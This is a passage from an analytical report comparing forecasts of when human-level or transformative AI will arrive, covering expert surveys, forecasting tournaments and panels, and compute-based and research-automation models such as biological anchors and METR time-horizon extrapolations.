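| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski advises against quoting only the 50% date. He summarises the pooled result as the median expert giving a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This "median expert" is a construction, since nobody answered a question about either year. The range between those years also leaves out most of the disagreement among the experts. The middle half of their probabilities runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

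### Whether the two questions belong together

If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the two questions are imperfect measurements of one opinion, and pooling them with equal weight is a fair compromise unless there is a reason to trust one more. Even so, 2073 would be the midpoint of an unstable opinion, and the experts might not endorse it if they saw both questions.

If HLMI and FAOL are different events, it is hard to say what the pooled date of 2073 refers to. Adamczewski's summary refers to automating "all tasks or occupations". If either one is enough, even odds would arrive no later than the HLMI date of 2047, because the chance that at least one has happened by a given year can't be lower than the chance of HLMI alone. If both must happen, even odds can't arrive before the FAOL date, which is 2110 in his calculation. The pooled date fits neither reading because it is the date of even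 odds when a coin toss decides which of the two events each expert forecasts.

Adamczewski has moderate confidence in pooling and defends it by pointing out that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree. Anyone who rejects pooling on principle should report those separately too. This is a good argument for publishing the separate results, but the case for combining those two wordings is stronger than the case for pooling HLMI and FAOL. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings ask about the same event and differ only in whether the respondent gives the year or the probability. The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in their definitions, their assumptions and the questions that come before them, and some respondents may have read FAOL as being about adoption. The pooled curve reasonably summarizes AI researchers' views on full automation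 in general, but the separate curves are better for estimating the date of either defined event.

### How many years can come from analysis alone

An analyst could get any of the following dates for even odds from the same 2023 answers.

| Answers used | 50% by |
|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed-probabilities wording only | about 2040 |
| HLMI, both wordings | 2047 |
| HLMI, fixed-years wording only | about 2057 |
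| HLMI and FAOL pooled | 2073 |
| FAOL, both wordings, Adamczewski's calculation | 2110 |
| FAOL, both wordings, as published | 2116 |

The technical choices matter least. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's HLMI date from 2059 to 2060. Adamczewski's FAOL date differs from the published one by six years, although he used the same type of curve and the same averaging. Replacing the gamma curve or using the median instead of the mean has little effect on the date for a 50% probability.

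Deciding which answers to count matters much more. Using only one of the two wordings moves the HLMI date about seven years earlier or ten years later, depending on the wording. Pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers moves the HLMI date 26 years later and Adamczewski's FAOL date 37 years earlier. The choice of analysis alone can therefore move the date for human-level machines from before 2050 to well after it.

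## Forecasting panels, tournaments and prediction platforms

AI Impacts' 2023 survey took people about 16 minutes, and they faced no penalty for careless answers. Other researchers have tried to get more considered forecasts by choosing people for their forecasting record, returning to the same people with the same questions, and rewarding accuracy or good written reasons. They also write resolution rules, which define in advance what counts as the event, so that someone can later score the answers.

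It is hard to reward forecasters for accuracy when the event may be decades away. One alternative is reciprocal scoring, which rewards them for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This gives them a reason to think hard now, but it also rewards them for matching any mistake the others share.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran for four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts and the reasons for them, and could win prizes for the quality of those reasons. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

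There is no agreed test for AGI, so the institute asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2012–13 survey, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Bostrom would be 127 in 2100, so people who gave a high probability for that year were presumably forecasting AGI itself rather than his statement.

| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
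| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

If the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2077 for the superforecasters and about 2056 for the experts as a whole. The experts' figures are weak evidence of what AI researchers thought, because most of the 12 to 15 experts worked on other subjects, such as nuclear or biological risk, and only five were AI specialists.

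During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to this question shrank by 42%, while the spread of the AI specialists' answers tripled. There were only five specialists, so one person changing their mind could have caused that increase. The superforecasters may have converged because they found each other's arguments persuasive, or because reciprocal scoring rewarded agreement.

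Teams arguing for later dates doubted that making models larger would keep improving them. They also thought that training data might run out, or that the last steps to AGI might be the hardest. Those arguing for earlier dates pointed to the speed of recent progress, and their opponents replied that this gave too much weight to a few years. Both sides cited war, since it could start an AI arms race or slow research.

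A second question in the tournament used four tests instead of Bostrom's verdict. A single AI system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to expose it as an AI, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date for this "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median was 2046 both for all experts and for the nine AI specialists who answered. The superforecasters therefore expected a system to pass all four tests well before Bostrom would call anything AGI.

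The institute asked about AGI and TAI directly in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median forecast among 78 superforecasters was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The tournament forecast for Bostrom's verdict is about 42% for that year, using the same straight-line estimate as before. The follow-up defined TAI as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak, and the superforecasters gave that a 3.8% chance by 2070.

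Some of the follow-up answers contradict each other. The 23 AI specialists gave a median probability of 15% to growth above 15% by 2070 when the question called it TAI, but only 5% to the same growth by 2100 when the question omitted the label. Among the superforecasters, about 26% gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by 2072). The follow-up offered no rewards and no discussion, so participants may have taken less care than in the tournament. Still, the contradictions show that wording effects as large as those in the AI Impacts surveys can also occur among people with excellent forecasting records.

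On each version of the question, the year by which the superforecasters gave a 50% chance was after 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress on questions that resolved by mid-2025, so it is unclear how far to trust the superforecasters' dates.

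### Samotsvety and Metaculus

Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records in earlier competitions, gave much earlier dates than the tournament's superforecasters. According to Hadshar, in January 2023 the group gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. A straight line between the first two points gives a 50% chance by about 2042, some 35 years earlier than the superforecasters' date. The two groups nearly agree on the chance by 2100, so they differed mainly about the first half of the century.

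Part of the difference may come from definitions. Samotsvety forecast when someone would develop a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. That test is very hard, but it only involves conversation, and Bostrom might require more. ChatGPT also came out between the two sets of forecasts. Even so, both groups had good forecasting records, so a claim about what the best forecasters think depends a good deal on which group it is based on.

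Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from anyone, and it reports having more than 3.89 million predictions on over 24,000 questions. Two of its questions are about AGI, one with a weaker set of tests and one with a stronger set. At the end of October 2022, the median was 2028 for the weaker set and 2040 for the stronger one. On 26 July 2026, the dates on Metaculus's list of AGI questions were August 2028 for the weaker set, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. In almost four years, the date for the stronger set moved about eight years earlier, while the date for the weaker set hardly changed.

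Hadshar explains that the tournament's four tests for advanced AI are harder than those in the weaker Metaculus definition and easier than those in the stronger one, which includes some of the same tests. A system could pass tests like these and still be unable to do most paid work, so forecasts of 2028 and 2032 are compatible with a date after 2050 for HLMI or TAI. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in questions about it. Some of the tournament's teams argued that Metaculus forecasts were too optimistic about AI to be given much weight.

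### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a three-year panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. The institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys in which participants give numerical forecasts and their reasons.

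Panelists in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The experts' median probability was 80%, and their conditional median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their conditional median year was 2047.

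Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the experts see a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057 and a 60% chance that it comes after 2050 or never. The superforecasters see a 40% chance by 2047. If their dates are as spread out as the experts', they reach 50% in about 2055.

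This calculation treats the panel as one person who holds both median views. It works best if panelists who give AGI a lower chance also give it later dates, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions. It also assumes that the probability rises at a constant rate between 2050 and 2065, and that the panel would agree AGI exists in the same year it arrives. If panelists would need a few years to agree, they expect AGI to arrive somewhat earlier than 2057.

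For the panel, AGI means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a footnote to the results, the Forecasting Research Institute instead describes it as AI that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but panelists presumably based their forecasts on the full definition.

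The panel's definition is stricter than HLMI in that it requires a product on sale and compares it with very good professionals. But it leaves out physical work and allows higher costs, so on balance it looks easier to meet. Yet the panel's date for even odds is about 15 years later than the December 2024 survey's date of 2042. Including economists and policy researchers probably doesn't explain this, because forecasts differed little between professions in the first three waves. The phrase "every occupation" may matter more, since questions about occupations also produced much later dates than questions about tasks in the AI Impacts surveys.

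Panelists also forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is for events like the rise of humans. On average the experts gave a 24% chance of level 9 and 11% of level 10. That adds up to a 35% chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture's, which is close to the definition of TAI. The same panel gives a lower chance, roughly 20%, of AGI by 2039. Some panelists may think that AI could transform society before it meets the AGI definition. But the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, which may explain part of the difference.

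The superforecasters gave these two levels a combined 31.5% chance by 2040. In the tournament's earlier follow-up survey, superforecasters gave TAI a 3.8% chance by 2070. Progress between the two forecasts may explain some of the difference, but the definitions probably explain more, since agriculture transformed society without making output grow by 15% in a year.

The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025, so it could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are small, but a change in who responded can't explain them.

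In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, but in the eighth wave their AGI date was three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI systems have outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts on benchmarks, so both groups may move their dates even earlier.

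### Forecasting what other panelists will think

The panel's AGI question is about what panelists will agree on, so the institute can score it. An earlier question of this kind led to a correction. In the first wave, panelists read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute's report originally presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

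The share of votes a panelist expects a scenario to receive can differ from the probability she gives that scenario. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%. A colleague who is certain of rapid progress, but expects only 17% of the panel to recognise it, would give the same answer. Readers therefore can't tell from the 17% how likely either panelist thinks rapid progress is.

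After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and at least one has said that he did. The institute's researchers defended the question by arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" without a judge, and that a stubborn person's prediction of what others will say can still be informative. Those are good reasons to ask about the panel, but also asking the experts for their own probabilities would have shown what they themselves expected.

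The essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that panelists had only three scenarios to choose from. Even the slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less than that by 2030 still had to count their forecast under the slow scenario. The institute correctly replied that the "best matching" scenario covers such cases, but readers can't tell how many of the "slow" votes represent progress slower than that scenario describes.

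The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the problem with shares, because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree that AGI had arrived. That probability can still differ from a panelist's own probability of AGI. Suppose someone gives AGI an 85% chance by 2100, with a 90% chance that the majority will recognise it if it arrives and a 20% chance that they will wrongly declare it if it doesn't. Her answer would be 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 20% = 79.5%, almost exactly the panel's median. With other assumptions, her answer could be higher than her own probability of AGI.

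### Economists, AI specialists and superforecasters compared

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used very similar scenarios to separate how fast AI will improve from what it will do to the economy, two questions that a date for TAI combines. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 52 AI specialists (27 in industry and 25 in policy). The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, with extra prizes for the best reasons. The researchers checked the answers for contradictions and invited participants to revise them, which might have caught some of the contradictions in the 2022 follow-up.

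Karger and colleagues asked experts for eight hours of their time, and only about 3% of the 4,866 they contacted finished the survey, compared with the 10% who replied to AI Impacts in December 2024. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, but reweighting their answers by experience and region had little effect on the results.

The groups largely agreed about the pace of progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. The economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average and the superforecasters 12.6%, and the middle half of the AI specialists gave it between 5% and 20%. These figures are well below the 23% from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asked for a share of votes instead. We would expect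 this difference if asking for a share of votes pushes low numbers up, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies asked different people.

The groups differed more about the economy. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US output growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid |
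|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Even with such capable AI in 2030, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The median economist gave growth in that period a 10% chance of exceeding 7% in the rapid scenario, and the median AI specialist gave it a 10% chance of exceeding 9.3%. Both figures are far below the 15% that defined TAI in the tournament's follow-up, although that threshold applied to world output in a single year and these are five-year averages for the United States. A few AI specialists forecast growth well above 10%.

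The economists cited slow adoption, ageing populations, shortages of infrastructure and the record of earlier general-purpose technologies as reasons for expecting nothing unusual overall. Karger and colleagues calculated that most of the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon it would exist. Opinions varied more within each group than between the groups.

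If an economist doubts that even very capable AI could push economic growth to 15% a year, evidence that AI is improving faster than expected gives her little reason to predict an earlier date for transformative AI.

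## Models based on computing power and AI research

The best-known quantitative models of AI progress estimate when AI will reach a technical capability and mostly leave out its economic effects, so doubts about economic growth have little bearing on them. Their crossing date is the year in which a developer can afford the computation needed to train an AI system with that capability. The best known of these models, from 2020, had a median date of about 2052. Newer models also include the effect of AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors, and the latest versions of these models give dates between 2027 and 2034.

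### The crossing formula

Training a large AI model takes so many arithmetic operations that modellers count them in powers of ten. On this scale, 10²⁷ operations is 27, and each increase of one means ten times as many operations.

Most modellers project *effective* computation, which is the number of operations a developer can pay for multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use them. An algorithm that gives the same performance with a tenth of the operations adds one unit, just as ten times as many chips would. If effective computation starts at C0 in year t0 and grows by g units a year, the amount available in year t is

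C(t) = C0 + g(t − t0)

Here g is the sum of the growth rates of spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, because multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms.

Nobody knows the required amount, R, so the modeller gives it a probability distribution. Suppose R, also in log units, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. The event has happened by year t if R is no greater than C(t), which has the probability

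F(t) = Φ((C0 + g(t − t0) − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Since Φ(0) is 50%, the median date comes when C(t) equals μ, at t0 + (μ − C0)/g. The spread doesn't affect the median, only how far the other dates lie from it.

As a made-up example, suppose C0 is 27 in 2025, μ is 37 and σ is 4. Developers are then ten units short of the average requirement. Growth of 0.4 units a year would close the gap in 25 years, and growth of 0.2 units a year would close it in 50.

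| | g = 0.4 | g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 2043 | 2062 |
| Median date | 2050 | 2075 |
| Upper quartile | 2057 | 2088 |
| Probability by 2050 | 50% | 11% |

A tenfold error in the computing requirement moves the median date by only 2.5 years at the faster growth rate and 5 years at the slower one, whereas halving the growth rate delays it by 25 years.

Both rates are slow by recent standards. METR is a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that a leading developer's computation grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows fivefold. Together they add about 1.1 units a year, which would close the same ten-unit gap by 2034.

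If growth is steady, F(t) always approaches 100%, so a modeller who thinks growth may stall, or that no amount of training would be enough, has to add that possibility separately.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote her biological anchors report for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated R by comparison with the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence.

Cotra's main calculation starts with an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. She assumed that a transformative AI model would need about ten times as much, because its design might be less efficient than the brain's.

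The next step is to estimate how much computation training would take. An AI model learns by trial and error, so the total depends on how many tries it needs and how much computation each one takes. A person can label a photograph after about a second of thought, but may need months to design an experiment and find out whether it worked. A model that had to finish the whole experiment before it got any feedback would use far more computation per try. Cotra calls the amount of thinking per try the effective horizon. She used a range of horizons because nobody knows how far developers can break the hardest tasks into short ones. She calculates R from the size of the model, the number of tries (extrapolated from existing models) and the horizon.

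Cotra also made estimates that skip this calculation. The lifetime anchor counts the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. The evolution anchor, the most demanding, counts everything that animals' nervous systems computed while evolution produced the brain. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the report, the estimates run from 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. Growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year would take 70 years to cover that range.

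Cotra weighted each anchor and merged them into one distribution for R, the computation needed to train a transformative model. She then used trends in algorithmic efficiency, hardware prices and willingness to spend to project how much computation a developer could afford, and calculated the probability that this amount would reach R by each year.

Epoch AI gives the result as an 8% chance of TAI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the median as 2050. Epoch AI interpolated some of the figures in its review, which may explain the difference.

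The date of 2040, often described as the revised date from biological anchors, comes from an update that Cotra published two years later. Epoch AI lists it as her personal forecast, not as output of the model, though she still used the model to reach it. She had become more confident that scaling up existing methods would lead to TAI. She had also lowered her threshold for what would count as TAI, so part of the 12-year change comes from forecasting a less demanding event.

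The past trends in prices, spending and efficiency and the training costs of existing models are measurements. The brain's computation, the factor of ten, the horizon, the weights and the future of the trends are judgements. Sarma and colleagues call the model fragile because modest changes in such inputs can move the date by decades. They also report critics' objections that a brain's computation may not be the relevant quantity and that a breakthrough in algorithms could make the estimates obsolete.

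### Bounding a date instead of pinpointing it

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, accepts most of these criticisms but still finds the model useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he grants that it treats computation as the only major obstacle, which it probably isn't, and that nobody is likely to build TAI by brute-force trial and error on very long tasks. He uses the model to decide which probabilities a reasonable person could hold. Its median is not a best guess in the way a climate model's projected temperature is, because the model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter.

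| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 a developer could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once, and that by 2100 it could afford to repeat the computation of evolution. Someone who expects TAI after 2060 therefore needs a reason other than a shortage of computation. Karnofsky takes two seriously: developers may be unable to set up suitable training for some crucial tasks, and some tasks may be impossible to learn by trial and error.

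The argument is weaker against early dates, because a better algorithm could make the crossing happen much earlier than projected. The probabilities also come from Karnofsky, not the model. He writes that he would be "at least mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by 2060, which he would normally translate into a probability of 60–65%. He lowers this to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. The bounding argument can't show whether the median falls before or after 2050, because a range of 25% to 75% for 2060 is compatible with either.

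### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI based their estimates on the performance of language models instead of the brain. Their Direct Approach uses scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors in guessing the next word shrink as the computation used to train it grows.

As a model's errors shrink, a judge needs more text to tell its writing from a person's. Suppose each word gives an ideal judge 0.001 units of evidence on average, where one unit changes the natural logarithm of the odds by one. To reach odds of 20 to 1 that a machine wrote the text, the judge needs ln 20, or about 3 units, which takes about 3,000 words. If more training cuts the evidence per word to a tenth, the judge needs about 30,000 words. A model whose writing could pass for a scientist's over a whole research paper could presumably do the thinking that goes into one.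 The scaling law then gives the computation required to train such a model.

The Direct Approach estimates how much computation it would take to train a system that imitates human researchers closely. Sarma and colleagues explain that this is an upper bound on the requirement. A system might become good at research without imitating people so closely. The modellers compare the estimate with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency. The date usually quoted for the Direct Approach is about 2033, some two decades before the median from biological anchors, although both models estimate when developers will be able to afford enough computation.

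The scaling law and the recent growth rates come from experiments. The modeller has to judge how long the text must be, how far real judges fall short of an ideal one, and whether writing like a scientist means being able to do the job. The bound also depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the models that researchers fitted it to.

### Letting AI speed up AI research

Biological anchors and the Direct Approach assume that effective computation grows at a rate unaffected by AI's abilities. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 uses the biological anchors method to estimate how much computation is required, but makes growth depend on AI. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective computation is needed to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Each newly automated task frees human effort and adds AI labour.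 The extra research makes software more efficient, which increases effective computation and allows AI to take over more tasks.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out an equation that many such models share:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because twice as many researchers working at once produce less than twice as much. The exponent β is above 0, because new ideas get harder to find. If L stays the same, growth in A gradually slows. But if AI does the research, L is the computation C devoted to it multiplied by A, and the equation becomes

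dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. When λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take a little over five years in total. When λ = 0.4 and β = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so the growth rate falls unless developers add computation.

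Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, and Ord argues that even growth towards infinity is less likely than the equation implies. Each improvement requires researchers or AI systems to run experiments and train the next model. Efficiency can grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time for each round of this work shrinks towards zero. If it can't shrink that far, progress may still be faster than exponential. This objection is stronger against forecasts of what happens after AI takes over research than against forecasts of when it does.

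Davidson's model, with his own settings, gave 2040 for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project. Computation and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the median moves forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that also includes effects on the wider economy, gives 2034. Since Davidson's requirement came from the same method as Cotra's, the shift in his median suggests that her median of about 2052 also reflects outdated growth rates.

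The growth rates are the best-measured part of Davidson's model. The requirement and the gap between 20% and full automation are judgements.

Kwa's model for METR shows how much of this structure survives in a simpler form. It has eight parameters and dates the automation of 99% of AI research. The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, depends on effective computation (C × S, where S is software efficiency) and on the level E at which AI can do half of them:

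f = 1 / (1 + (E/CS)^v)

The parameter v sets how quickly progress turns into automation. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. If 1/v is 3, going from half of the tasks to 99% requires about a million times as much effective computation. At the current growth rate of about 13-fold a year, this takes 5.4 years. A developer whose AI could do half of the tasks in January 2026 would therefore reach 99% in mid-2031.

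The full model adds a feedback loop, slower growth in computation after 2029 and less automation at the start, and its median date is 2032. Kwa assumed that people would remain the bottleneck on every task AI can't do, so automating 90% of the work speeds up research labour by at most ten times. He found that the date would move past 2036 only if slow automation was combined with strongly diminishing returns, if growth in computing and staff stalled, or if someone deliberately slowed progress.

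Kwa describes his parameter ranges as "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date it gives. He also doubts that anyone could test it on earlier data, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a curve fitted to its results gives a 50% chance of success.

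In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month of 167 hours is about ten times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), while the AI Futures Project estimates that it has doubled about every four months more recently.

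| Horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 100 working years | 13.6 | late 2030 | spring 2034 |

Even at the slower rate, AI would reach a horizon of 100 years well before 2050. Reaching it only in 2050 would require an average doubling time of about 21 months. Forecasters who place TAI after 2050 therefore have to assume that the trend will slow a great deal or that it leaves out something TAI requires.

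The starting point is uncertain too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The Mythos figure is therefore only a lower bound, and researchers can't yet check whether later models follow the trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, pointed out in December 2025 that longer tasks cost far more to build and to time people on, and he worried that METR would have to give up measuring horizons by 2027. He also noted that the people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those timed on shorter ones.

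Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect doublings to speed up, because an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in September 2029. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the horizon reaches 100 years in early 2035.

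Slower growth in computing power would have a similar effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* combines a simple model of research with OpenAI's projections of its computing budget up to 2030. Under these assumptions, AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, provided that it doesn't start to improve its own software explosively. The 2029 date comes from the trend as of 2025, before the recent faster results.

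A system with a one-month horizon would still be a long way from TAI. It would fail half of the month-long tasks, and METR's tasks are software problems with scorable results. They include no physical work and little of the negotiation or changing instructions that make up much of many jobs. Completing a task in a test also doesn't mean that firms will reorganise around the system, the step that the economists in the previous section doubted most.

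### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has tried to connect software ability to wider milestones with a three-stage model, which has 33 parameters by METR's count. The model first estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI system that could replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. It then projects the growth of AI's research taste, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI can replace the human researchers as well. Finally, it projects how quickly AI improves itself, up to a system that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project describes the translation from research ability to these general abilities as very rough, so the later milestones, which are nearest to TAI, are the least certain.

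The project initially used a time horizon as the requirement for an Automated Coder. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The shape of the trend matters even more. He found that assuming steady exponential growth, with his other settings unchanged, delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. According to a calculation in METR's note, the parameter for how the difficulty of doublings changes could by itself move the date from 2028 to 2049.

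Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement in August. Their preferred one uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The wait for an Automated Coder is then

d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is today's uplift, U* is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and five months. The table changes one of them at a time and counts from August 2026.

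| Inputs | Doublings | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | spring 2030 |

The evidence on the current uplift is inconsistent, although it should be the easiest of the three to measure. A METR experiment found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at 4 times in April 2026. The AI Futures Project suspects that employees overestimate it, but uses the growth in their answers as evidence for the doubling time. That growth is hard to interpret because the earlier figure was a median from 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean from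 a different survey.

The other new method extrapolates revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it develops an Automated Coder. Revenue is well measured, but it depends on prices and on how much computation a company sets aside for customers, as well as on AI capability.

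The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence, although he had chosen the parameters for all of them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but Eli Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model.

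The project's dates have moved both later and earlier. Its April 2025 model put a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027 or 2028. The rebuilt model of December 2025 put it in 2032. Most of the delay came from correcting errors in how the earlier model handled research automation, including a bug and a failure to allow for diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

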